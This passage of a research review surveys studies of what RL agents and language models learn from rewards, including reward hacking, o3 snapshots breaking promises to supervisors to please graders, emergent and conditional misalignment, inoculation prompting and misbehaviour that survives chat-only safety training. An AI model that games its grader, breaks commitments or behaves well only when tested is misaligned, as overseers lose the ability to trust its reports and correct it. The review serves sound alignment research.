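An agent can also lose good behavior when the reward changes. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) study agents that must choose between finishing a task and following a rule of conduct. The agents first learn in an environment where people sometimes reward one and sometimes the other, then move to a "sandbox" that rewards only finishing the task.

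Their theoretical learner counts past rewards. With a neutral starting point, its probability of breaking the rule in a given situation is

(1 + times the task was rewarded) ÷ (2 + all times it has met the situation)

After 100 occasions on which only following the rule earned reward, this probability is 1 in 102, and it takes another 100 occasions in the sandbox to reach a half. The first violation is likely to come much sooner because the small probabilities add up. They are 1/102 on the first sandbox occasion, 2/103 on the second and 3/104 on the third, so an evaluator who checks one decision on each occasion is more likely than not to have seen a violation by the 12th. After 1,000 training occasions instead of 100, the probability takes 1,000 sandbox occasions to reach a half, and the evaluator is more likely than not to have seen a violation by the 37th. Ten times as much training therefore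 delays the point at which violations become as likely as not tenfold, but delays the first violation only about threefold. When many copies of an agent run at once, the first violation comes sooner.

Earlier training protects a learner much less if the learner forgets. If it moves its probability a tenth of the way toward each new result, as a temporal-difference learner with a learning rate of 0.1 moves a forecast, it will break the rule at least half the time after seven occasions in the sandbox, no matter how long it trained beforehand.

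Brennan and colleagues tested small neural networks on 144 situations. In 60 of these, people never rewarded finishing the task. The networks encountered each situation about 139 times before entering the sandbox and about 21 times in it. Some trained only on the newest observation. Others used replay and also trained on stored observations from their whole history. All the networks took the same number of training steps on batches of the same size.

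For networks that learned to predict which action would earn reward, the probability of breaking the rule in those 60 situations exceeded 0.97 without replay, after an average of 3.5 sandbox occasions per situation. With full replay, it was 0.12 after an average of 21 occasions per situation. The counting learner's probability reached 0.13.

The replaying networks were still training on the old rewards, because most of the observations in their training batches came from the environment that rewarded good conduct. By the end of the sandbox phase, about 13% of the stored observations of a given situation (21 of every 160) came from the sandbox, and the networks' probability of breaking the rule was close to that share. They had accurately learned the average across the two environments in their stored observations, and nothing suggests that they had become attached to the rule.

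Replay preserves bad behavior in the same way. When networks trained in the sandbox first and met each situation about 14 times, those with full replay still broke the rule about 10% of the time after 20,000 rounds in the human environment. Networks without replay fell below 10% within about 30 rounds, before they could have met most of the situations even once. Each update evidently changed their behavior in situations besides the one they had just met.

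Brennan and colleagues also trained networks with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, to repeat actions that had earned reward. With full replay, these networks always followed the rule throughout the sandbox phase. Their persistence may have the same cause as avoidance in Prasad's agents, since a network that never breaks the rule never receives the sandbox's reward for breaking it. The reward-predicting networks, by contrast, learned which action would have earned reward regardless of which one they took.

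Despite this perfect record, the REINFORCE networks had not learned to follow the rule at all stakes. Brennan and colleagues offered them tasks with higher stakes than any in training. At twice the training maximum, the networks with full replay broke the rule 69% of the time. The reward-predicting networks with full replay broke it only 9% of the time, though they had been less consistent in the sandbox.

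### From pursuing a goal to valuing it

Shah and colleagues define a goal by behavior alone. An agent has the goal of collecting shields if it collects them well, whether or not anything inside it represents shields or wants them. This definition helps predict what an agent will do, but habits also count as goals under it.

Some evidence suggests that the CoinRun agents' running right was closer to a habit than to an attempt to get reward. Langosco and colleagues' agents used an actor-critic design, so the researchers could compare an agent's actions with its forecast of reward. The forecast was highest near the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The forecast peaked just before the wall, so an agent trying to reach the place with the highest forecast should have stopped there or come back. In all 114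 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The forecasts had shaped its policy during training, but the policy didn't use them afterwards.

No such test exists for the agent that hoarded keys. One could let it resume learning with a new lever that produces only a key, as Parkinson and colleagues did with rats and a visual cue. It would probably learn to press the lever, because its critic's forecast would rise whenever it got a key, and this rise strengthens the action that came before it. If no chests followed, the forecast would fall. But the agent might keep pressing, since a policy gradient has no systematic tendency to weaken an action that earns the same as the alternatives. Continued pressing would suggest that a rat valued the cue for itself, but this agent could still be pressing because the forecast had strengthened that action before disappearing.

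A small penalty for each press would make the test stricter, because an agent shaped only by reward and predictions of reward should then eventually stop. Keys could have lasting value in this sense only if the network had learned to evaluate outcomes for itself, by planning or by learning within its memory. Langosco and colleagues' agents had no memory from one moment to the next, and their experiments were not designed to look for planning.

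## What do language models take from the rewards they are trained on?

The agents in CoinRun had no way to think about the program that scored them. A language model is trained on text about graders and rewards before its reinforcement learning begins, so it could learn to aim at the grader's approval. It could also learn to aim at whatever tends to accompany approved answers, much as the CoinRun agents learned to run to the right. Experiments on language models have found signs of both kinds of learning.

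### Setting the grader against everyone else

A model whose goal is to please its grader and a model whose goal is to do what its developers intend will write the same code as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore taught models that the grader rewards something other than what the developers want.

At first the researchers changed only one belief at a time. They fine-tuned a model on documents about an authority that liked list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in the programming language Python, and counted how often the model then used them. This failed on models whose aims they already knew. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European Union law required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership must support the law, so it started using comprehensions to please them.

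The method that worked gave two authorities, the grader and the users, opposing preferences. The researchers described a fictional world for each authority and preference, and a language model expanded each description into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. One copy of the model being studied trained on documents in which the grader favored comprehensions and users favored ordinary loops. Another copy trained on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents never showed an AI model following either preference, because the copies might then have just imitated it. Both copies then did the same programming tasks.

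The measure is the difference between the two copies' rates. If the copy that believes the grader likes comprehensions uses them in 80% of its programs and the other copy uses them in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that ignored both authorities would have a gap of zero, and one that followed users would have a negative gap. A general tendency to use comprehensions would raise both rates and cancel out. Højmark and colleagues usually report the gap in log odds, because a rate already near 0% or 100% can't move much further.

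They also used two other coding style choices: whether to use single or double quotation marks, and how a program handles errors. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and the fictional EU law, which served as a control because a coding model has little reason to care about it.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. For example, the version trained to please the grader favored it over users by 81 points. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. Højmark and colleagues think the training was at fault, because the original model already favored the grader and this version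 had learned its new aim least well. All three versions learned from a fairly small number of examples, so the check may be weak evidence about preferences that form over a long reinforcement learning run.

### What o3 learned about its grader

Højmark and colleagues then studied four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each snapshot to cover every pair of authorities and every style preference in both directions. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gaps in the grader's favor grew from the early snapshots to the late ones. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the later snapshots had not simply become more responsive to any belief the documents gave them. The growth was clear on the short Python tasks and on a task involving a promise, but weaker and less certain on two other sets that the researchers examined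 closely.

In the promise task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, and then needs the tool to finish its work. The late snapshot, the version of o3 mentioned earlier, broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The early snapshot's rates were 40% and 24%. Changing this belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late snapshot and about two in the early one.

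The late snapshot broke promises in about 87% of cases even before it saw any documents, so the documents may not have taught it to do so. It behaved as if it already assumed that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and its behavior changed when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. In the early snapshot, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, possibly because they all discussed honesty so much. The results were similar in a second task, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. The gap between the two sets of documents was small in the early snapshot and much larger in the late one.

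Some of the late snapshot's written reasoning was explicit. In one example the researchers selected, it wrote that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then wrote that the grader would run tests and that an honest answer would fail them, so it made the promise and broke it.

Training a model to hack its rewards also increased the gap. Redwood Research had trained two models on coding tasks, which led them to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. Højmark and colleagues compared these models with the originals on the short Python tasks. For gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favor on list comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points. The model had apparently learned something more general than a trick for passing tests, since the documents never mentioned editing tests and using comprehensions was not the behavior that had earned the reward.

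For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood Research had independently formed the impression that Kimi K2.5 internalized its training less. So learning to hack seems to increase reward-seeking by very different amounts in different models.

### How this compares with spoiling the sugar

Devaluation experiments on rats and this experiment on language models follow the same plan. The experimenter changes something about the reward, leaves the trained response alone, and checks whether it changes anyway. Both methods also control for general effects, using a second nutrient that never came before sickness for the rats and a second authority whose preference opposed the grader's for the models.

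But sickness makes sugar less desirable, whereas the documents change which behavior earns the grader's approval without changing how desirable that approval is. They are more like telling a rat that the sugar has moved from the almond bottle to the banana bottle. Any rat that wanted the sugar would switch, whatever it wanted the sugar for. The method therefore can't distinguish a model that wants approval as an end from one that wants it as a means, for instance to avoid retraining.

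An experiment closer to devaluation would convince a model that its developers throw the scores away. A model that wanted high scores only to avoid retraining should then lose interest in them, whereas one that wanted them for their own sake should keep trying to please the grader. Højmark and colleagues did not run this experiment. The difference would matter after release, since a model that satisfies graders for some further purpose has no reason to continue once doing so no longer serves that purpose.

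The agent also has to learn about the change and recall it when acting. Balleine's well-fed rats kept pressing for food because they hadn't yet learned how little it was worth to them when full. Similarly, the fine-tuned models could answer direct questions about the documents but sometimes failed to recall them while working. A small gap could therefore mean that a model doesn't care about its grader, or that it didn't recall what it had learned. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training procedure many times to get reliable results, which makes it harder to interpret a failure to find reward-seeking in a new model.

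The o3 results come from a single training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They show what reinforcement learning can do to a model, but may not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Most of the tasks were also short and simple. Differences between the documents, such as one authority sounding more believable than another, could have affected the size of any one gap, but they probably don't explain why the gap grew, since every snapshot was trained on the same documents.

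### Honest answers that taught cheating

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) found a case in which never rewarding a hack wasn't enough to prevent reward hacking.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so a program could pass every test only by treating the wrong one as a special case. They told the model to pass the tests even if this required special-casing, and warned that it would otherwise get no reward. Under this instruction, 28% of its answers were hacks. The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem, kept only honest ones, and checked many by hand, which turned up two or three hacks that an automatic judge had missed. This left 146 examples. They then deleted the instruction from the prompts and trained the model on these examples.

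On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked significantly more than before. When the researchers trained it on the honest answers with the instruction still in the prompts, it hacked less.

This was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, but it is close to training by reward. If honest answers get a reward of 1, hacks get 0 and the baseline is 0, a policy gradient makes each honest answer more likely and the hacks contribute nothing to the update. Imitating only the honest answers does the same. The unusual step was removing the instruction between collecting the answers and training on them.

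The likely cause is the reasoning that the model wrote before each program. In half of the honest examples, the model mentioned the tests in its reasoning. In 32% it stated an intention to pass them, and in 20% it pointed out that one was wrong. In one example, it considered adding a special case for the incorrect test before deciding to write the correct program first. The instruction had prompted such thoughts, which would presumably have been rarer without it. Training therefore taught the model to think about passing tests without being asked, which made later hacking more likely.

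One reader suggested that training changed the reasoning more than the answers because the model started with weaker habits of reasoning, and that its answers then followed its reasoning. That would help explain why the same examples made GPT-4o hack more, but made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hack less. A model that already thinks about special-casing has little to learn from the reasoning, but can still learn from the honest answers. Even so, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini hacked more when trained without the instruction than with it.

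The examples could also contain a hidden signal, since a model can sometimes pass on a trait to a related model through text that seems to have nothing to do with that trait. The effect on GPT-4o suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Training on the programs with the reasoning removed would be a better test, and Azarbal and colleagues agreed it was worth doing.

Turner saw the result as a success for his view that reward strengthens the computations that lead to it. A reader objected that written reasoning is part of the model's output, so training on it makes similar reasoning more common. Turner's older claim was about computations inside the network, and training could make the same words more likely by strengthening different computations. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models absorb the written reasoning that accompanies a rewarded answer, but weaker evidence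 about their unwritten motives. Azarbal and colleagues think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack their rewards today.

### How far a small hack spreads

*School of Reward Hacks*, a 2025 paper by Taylor and colleagues, tests whether a model that learns harmless hacks will also misbehave in other ways. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the examples from that paper. The model then gave some misaligned (harmful or hostile) answers to unrelated questions. Training on very similar examples without the hacks did not have this effect. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow task leads to broad misbehavior. Its best-known cause is training on code with security flaws that the user didn't ask for.

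Reward hacking spreads from one exploit to others more readily in some models than in others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. After fine-tuning on some of these exploits, models in the GPT-OSS family used others significantly more often. Qwen models did so only when the prompt explicitly asked them to hack.

Training examples can lead to misaligned answers without containing hacks or anything harmful. Tan and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on unusual tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it gave some misaligned answers, but training on popular tastes did not have this effect.

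Training on plain factual errors can make a model misaligned in unrelated areas. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to mathematics problems, sorted into five levels of wrongness. Training on the least wrong answers led to misaligned responses on about 4% of unrelated questions, and training on the most wrong answers led to them on over 60%, with little loss of ability. Afterwards, the model gave wrong answers when it wrote freely, but it still assigned higher probability to the true answers in multiple-choice questions. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to assert things it did not believe, and that this tendency was what spread to the unrelated questions.

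To test this, they taught the model false versions of 12 recent news events in two ways. For one set of training examples, they had told the model to assert the false claim and never admit that it was false. For the other, they had given it a coherent story about a world in which the claim was true. They removed the instruction and the story before training. The story version produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events, and it usually led the model to believe the claim more deeply. Belief can't be the only factor, since the story version produced less misalignment even when the model's remaining belief in the truth was equally strong in both versions.

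This also matters for the work of Højmark and colleagues, who trained models on documents that made false claims about graders. The documents described a consistent world, which resembles the less harmful method. Any general tendency to misbehave would also tend to affect both copies of a model, so it wouldn't by itself create a gap between them in the grader's favor.

### Changing the lesson with an instruction

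If the context of an answer affects what a model learns from it, developers may be able to change what the model learns by changing the prompt. Inoculation prompting does this by asking for the unwanted behavior in the training prompts and leaving the request out afterwards.

Tan and colleagues first demonstrated it with harmless traits. They rewrote the answers to short mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters, then trained GPT-4.1 on them. The model learned both habits and carried them over to ordinary conversation. They also trained it on the same answers with a statement in every prompt that the model always spoke Spanish. It later answered in English, still often in capitals. When the prompts had an instruction about capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish in ordinary letters.

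This resembles blocking in animals, where a cue gains no value if another cue already predicts the reward. Here the instruction already makes Spanish likely, so the model has little left to learn about speaking Spanish in general. The size of the effect can be roughly estimated with the single-parameter policy from the almond example, where training on an answer changes its log odds in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the answer's current probability. Suppose the model speaks Spanish 1% of the time by default, but 95% of the time when told to. The change is then proportional to 0.99 for a Spanish example without the instruction and 0.05 for one with it, about a twentieth as much.

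To test whether the model's expectations matter, Tan and colleagues first trained a small model to write in capitals when told that it was Alice and in Spanish when told that it was Bob. They then trained it on Spanish answers written in capitals. Telling the model during this second training that it was Bob reduced its later use of Spanish about as much as directly instructing it to speak Spanish did. The Alice prompt was less effective at reducing capitals, and they could not explain why.

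The method also reduced emergent misalignment. Models trained on insecure code, reward hacks or unusual tastes gave far fewer misaligned answers after training if the training prompts had described them as a malicious, evil assistant. Tan and colleagues suggest that without this instruction, a model treats such examples as evidence of bad intent and shifts its general character to match, whereas the instruction already accounts for the bad intent, so the character doesn't need to change. For insecure code, telling the model that its code often contained a subtle error also worked, but a similarly worded instruction that didn't mention errors did not.

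Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to reward hacking in a separate paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a small Qwen model on programs that just returned the answer expected by one visible test, then checked its new programs on two hidden tests as well. When the training prompts asked for code that worked only on the visible test, the model later wrote more correct programs and fewer hacks than a model trained without that request. With two of the four instructions they tried, it did better than before training, although every training example was a hack. It had probably learned to follow the task format and write proper code. Unrelated instructions, such as not to use C#, worked much worse.

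Another of their experiments resembles the coin and the wall. A model had to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In training, every review that mentioned ambiance scored 3 or 4, and every other review scored lower. The test reversed this pattern. When the training prompts included a statement that reviews about ambiance had higher scores, the model later relied much less on ambiance, and the best wording recovered most of the lost accuracy. Langosco and colleagues had needed levels with the coin in other places to weaken the link with the wall, whereas here a sentence in the prompt weakened the link with ambiance considerably.

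Wichers and colleagues found that the instructions that worked best for inoculation were usually those that produced the most unwanted behavior before training, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 across four settings. But inoculation also worked on the small Qwen model, even though none of their instructions made it hack before training. The instructions may have made hacks more likely without making them common enough to appear, or the model may have learned during training to hack only when it saw the instruction.

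Small changes in wording could matter a lot. In an experiment on flattery, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" that way. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) reports that, on a redesigned version of the same task, inoculated models rarely learned to correct a user's mistake, which requires more than holding back agreement.

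### What stays behind the prompt

A model that has learned to hack only when instructed retains the hacking behavior. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* argues that models tie what they learn to features of the training prompts, so any change of prompt can make a trait seem to disappear, even a desirable one. Varying the instruction's wording across training examples weakens this tie, so both desirable and unwanted traits carry over more to ordinary prompts.

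Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, looked for prompts that would bring back the unwanted behavior. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with instructions that described the model as malicious and evil. The model later gave misaligned answers even under harmless instructions, such as one that described it as a truth-seeking AI. The original model and one trained on secure code did not. The researchers also retested models trained on insecure code that users requested for teaching, because earlier researchers had found such models to be safe. When the test questions mentioned a class and a legitimate purpose, GPT-4.1 models trained this way gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time on average.

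In their most extreme example, the training data included 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. Without inoculation, a model asked for its name in that format claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then trained ten models with an inoculation prompt that told them to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. In nine of them, the claim almost disappeared when the test included no such instruction. When the test included the training instruction, the rate was close to 100%. An instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters also produced the claim at a substantial rate, so the models were responding partly to shared words rather than to the instruction's meaning. With a differently worded inoculation prompt, far fewer test prompts triggered the claim.

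Delamater's group asked whether extinction had weakened a rat's preference or only hidden it. Inoculated models often retain the behavior, but a test with ordinary prompts may not reveal it.

Training affects a model's answers to other questions less when the model wrote the training answers itself. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions while instructing it to do so. When they later repeated the instruction, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time if it had written the training answers, and 21.6% if another model had. After training on its own answers, it gave no misaligned answers when given a harmless variant of the instruction or its opposite. In a related experiment, however, training on its own answers did not help Qwen3-32B.

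Including the reasoning behind the answers also helped. When given the training instruction, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 3.1% of the time after training on wrong answers with their reasoning, and 6.3% after training on the same answers without it. In the experiment by Azarbal and colleagues, a model trained only on programs without special-casing had still picked up thoughts of special-casing from the reasoning. Here the reasoning probably explained that the user had asked for a wrong answer, which gave the model a harmless reason for giving one.

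In reinforcement learning, a model usually trains on its own answers and often writes out its reasoning, so less of the unwanted behavior may remain after inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues suggest this as one reason why MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who used inoculation in reinforcement learning at Anthropic, reported 75–90% less emergent misalignment. Dubiński's group did not run reinforcement learning, so their results don't show how much of the behavior the right prompt would bring back in models trained this way.

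## Do trained-in preferences survive further training of a language model?

A language model that picks up a preference in one round of training usually goes through more rounds before release. The later training may be unrelated to the preference, may discourage it, or may correct it in only some situations.

### Further training on something else

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, gave a model two preferences that are easy to measure because it didn't have them before. They wrote five rules for gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model with downloadable weights. One rule was to prefer six cheeses common in America to six European ones, and another was to be pro-America. The other three concerned harm, honesty and not gaming evaluations. They trained the model on invented documents about the rules, then on example answers that followed them, and then by reinforcement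 learning, in which a second model rewarded answers that followed the rules. Afterwards the model almost always chose one of the cheeses common in America over a European one, and an American company over a foreign one.

The researchers then continued reinforcement learning with rewards for other things, such as passing coding tests. The cheese preference mostly survived, as expected from a policy gradient when a choice has no effect on reward. The preference for America often faded, even when part of the training still rewarded the rules, so the end of the reward can't be the whole cause. Perhaps favoring American companies conflicts with the original model's habits of even-handedness in a way that a taste in cheese does not, but the researchers did not test this.

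Supervised fine-tuning can weaken a preference more, because it trains a model to imitate text from other sources. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals, and another on a similar number of questions and answers. On a 26-question test of compassionate reasoning about animals, the first copy scored 76.8% and the second 40.4%. They then trained both copies on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. After 2,500 of these, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%. After 5,000, they were 52.2% and 51.7%, with no reliable difference between them.

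The first copy clearly lost its advantage. The unrelated training raised the second copy's score by 11 points, so the test must partly measure skill at answering questions, which makes it harder to tell how much compassion the first copy lost. The comparison was also uneven because the documents contained about 27 times as much text about compassion as the answers did.

In a related experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that ordinary supervised fine-tuning greatly reduced compassion scores, while reinforcement learning for general helpfulness did not. This may be because supervised fine-tuning trains the model on answers from other sources, so an answer about farming that never mentions the animals teaches it not to mention them. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, and if compassion doesn't affect their reward, training doesn't push the model to become less compassionate.

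Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on five ordinary datasets, mostly with 1,600 examples each time, to produce 138 new models. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. Training on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, caused a rise this large in all 21 runs of the main experiment, while training on math problems or medical questions mostly left refusals intact. All five datasets consist of helpful answers, so helpfulness alone can't explain the difference. The general instructions may do more damage because they look more like the harmful requests.

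### Opinions across two stages of training

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked models' opinions during supervised fine-tuning and then preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the better-rated of two answers. They repeatedly asked Llama and Qwen models 550 questions on 11 topics and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. The fine-tuning datasets, WildChat (a collection of real chatbot conversations) and Alpaca, were not meant to teach opinions. Yet in one Llama model, fine-tuning on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training, while fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points.

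Bhatia and colleagues report that preference optimization then changed these opinions very little. Many of the changes they measured were small, but one method, SimPO, raised supportive answers by 27 points on climate change and 18 on immigration, more than Alpaca did. The researchers found a likely reason for the small changes. In popular datasets, the preferred and rejected answers mostly differ in style and take the same side, so the training hardly favors one opinion over another.

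To test this, the researchers built 9,453 pairs of answers that took opposite sides. Direct preference optimization (DPO) now raised support for immigration by 53 points when the preferred answers were supportive. PPO, a policy gradient method, still barely changed it. PPO penalizes a model for moving away from a reference model, which here was the version that had just finished supervised fine-tuning and already had the opinion. Such a penalty weakens a preference only if the reference model dates from before the preference formed.

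*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes similarly mixed results from studies that taught models values through documents. In one study, the effects could last through later reinforcement learning, but in another they tended to disappear when the models were trained to reason. According to Khursheed and colleagues, the same paper found that a small fraction of conflicting data was enough to erase the effects.

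### Training toward the opposite

OpenAI researchers found that emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow training on a narrow bad habit, is easy to reverse (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). They started with a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. After they fine-tuned it on secure code for 35 steps, or about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its test answers were misaligned, which amounted to a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned after the same number of steps.

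These numbers don't show that the good examples were 50 times as powerful as the bad ones, since far fewer than 6,000 bad ones might have been enough. The correction was also incomplete. When a wider range of misbehavior was tested, some kinds had not quite returned to normal after 180 steps, and the model corrected with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one corrected with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that retraining in the original domain undoes more of what the model learned, while retraining in another domain mainly stops the learned behavior from spreading.

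Models may be easy to correct because correction returns them to an earlier state. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that language models are "elastic", meaning that further fine-tuning tends to return them to the behavior they learned in pretraining, their initial training on enormous amounts of text. They fine-tuned Llama models in three equal stages and saved a copy after each. They then trained later copies on earlier copies' answers, and earlier copies on later copies' answers. Training toward an earlier copy always gave a lower training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the text it is learning. With Llama2-7B and Alpaca, for example, the loss was 0.159 going from the second copy to the first and 0.202 going from the first to the second. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327. The two directions also use different texts,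 so the loss may be lower because the earlier copies' answers are easier to predict.

In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on more positive reviews wrote more positively at first, but their positivity dropped faster once training on negative reviews began. The pattern was the same when safe and unsafe answers replaced the reviews. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

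Their explanation is a theorem about data compression. It implies that when a little new data arrives, a model's fit to each older dataset worsens in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. If the pretraining text is 1,000 times as large as the fine-tuning data, the fit to the fine-tuning data worsens on the order of 1,000 times as fast. But the theorem describes a model that fits all the datasets together, and ordinary fine-tuning no longer trains on the pretraining text. It better describes learners like Brennan and colleagues' replaying networks, which kept training on their old observations.

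*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the idea to single examples. It suggests that a model reverts most when trained on examples whose answers differ greatly from what the aligned model would predict.

GPT-4o probably didn't recover by returning to its pretrained state, though. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) found that models with only pretraining have a small or near-zero preference for harmless over harmful tasks, and that the preference emerges in later training. If GPT-4o is like the open-weight models in that study, the 120 examples must have brought back something it learned after pretraining.

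Reinforcement learning can also reward a model for breaking a rule it has learned. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems. After 60 steps, the models that had learned the five rules gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original model after the same training. By 120 steps the rates were about the same. A model that had learned the other rules, but not the one against harm, changed about as slowly, so the delay did not come from that rule in particular.

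The rules still appeared in the models' reasoning. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the rule-trained models argued that their rules didn't apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for the original model. So the further training had changed the models' behavior, but they could still recall the rules. Reminding them of the rules did not restore their earlier refusal rate.

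### Correcting only some situations

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that learned to hack its rewards in a realistic training setup and then received safety training. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the model wrote out its reasoning throughout, and the procedure removed this reasoning before grading the answer. As the model learned to hack, it also began to misbehave in other settings. The tests included chat questions, agentic tasks (where a model takes a series of actions on its own), and realistic sessions with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code.

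The researchers then trained the model on chat-like prompts using reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answers people rate highly. Misalignment fell to zero on the chat-like tests, but on some of the agentic tests, up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained. A developer who tested the model only in conversation would have thought the misalignment was gone.

Inoculation prompting worked better. It cut emergent misalignment by 75–90% in later tests that did not include the prompts presenting hacking as acceptable. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that models learn from pretraining text to associate hacking with bad character, and that permission to hack breaks this association. The timing of the permission also mattered. In this experiment, the model saw the same prompt when it produced its answers and when it trained on them. When the researchers instead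 added the permission to finished transcripts and trained a model to imitate them, that model still misbehaved, especially on agentic tests.

Learning to reward hack doesn't always lead to misalignment this broad. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o and o3-mini to cheat on coding problems, both models scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, though they became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. Khursheed and colleagues also found almost no severe misalignment after training models in coding environments that rewarded hacks.

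Dubiński and colleagues found a much smaller remnant. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations. Afterward, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. When a prompt asked it to format its answer as a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code training, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned. This figure is a share of all answers, whereas the 70% at Anthropic is a share of the earlier misalignment. The conversations had evidently removed most of the misbehavior in the coding format too, even though none of them used that format.

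Far more misaligned behavior remained when good and bad examples were mixed in a single round of training. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversations gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, but to 22.3% when the questions used the coding format. In another mixture, 20% of the examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model trained on this mixture answered ordinary questions normally, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. Because fish appeared only in the poisonous recipes, it gave the model a cue for when to misbehave.

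### Erased or only suppressed?

A model that no longer shows a preference may have lost it, or may still have it in a form that ordinary tests don't reveal. In rats, the first of two learned flavor associations sometimes returned after three weeks. Waiting doesn't change a language model with fixed weights, so researchers need other methods to tell which has happened.

One way to test whether later training erased a preference or only suppressed it is to teach the preference again and count the examples needed. Suppose a model that once had the preference relearns it from 100 examples, while a model that never had it needs 1,000. If the two behaved identically before this test, something inside the first model must have survived. Both models need to have had the same later training, since that training might itself make a model quicker to learn. Equal speeds would suggest erasure without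 proving it, because the later training may have strengthened a competing response that slows relearning.

None of the experiments above made this comparison. Ji and colleagues came closest, finding that models turned negative faster after more positive training. But those models had not previously been fine-tuned to write negative reviews, so at most they were returning toward their pretrained behavior.

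Changing the context can reveal a hidden preference, but it can't show that a preference is gone, because nobody can try every prompt. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two Qwen models exploited a loophole in nearly 100% of attempts during training, when the prompt told them about it, but almost never did in tests without that instruction. The paper concludes that the hacking depended on the prompt and was not deeply internalized. As with other inoculated models, though, the tendency to hack may remain and appear only under certain prompts. Comparing the trained models with the original ones under the same instruction would show how much of the hacking came from training, since a prompt that points out a loophole might lead any model to use it.

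For each original model, Cao and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied the probes unchanged to the 138 fine-tuned versions. In every version, the probe's score at the end of the request was higher for the harmful request in at least 99.8% of harmful–harmless pairs. This included a version that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

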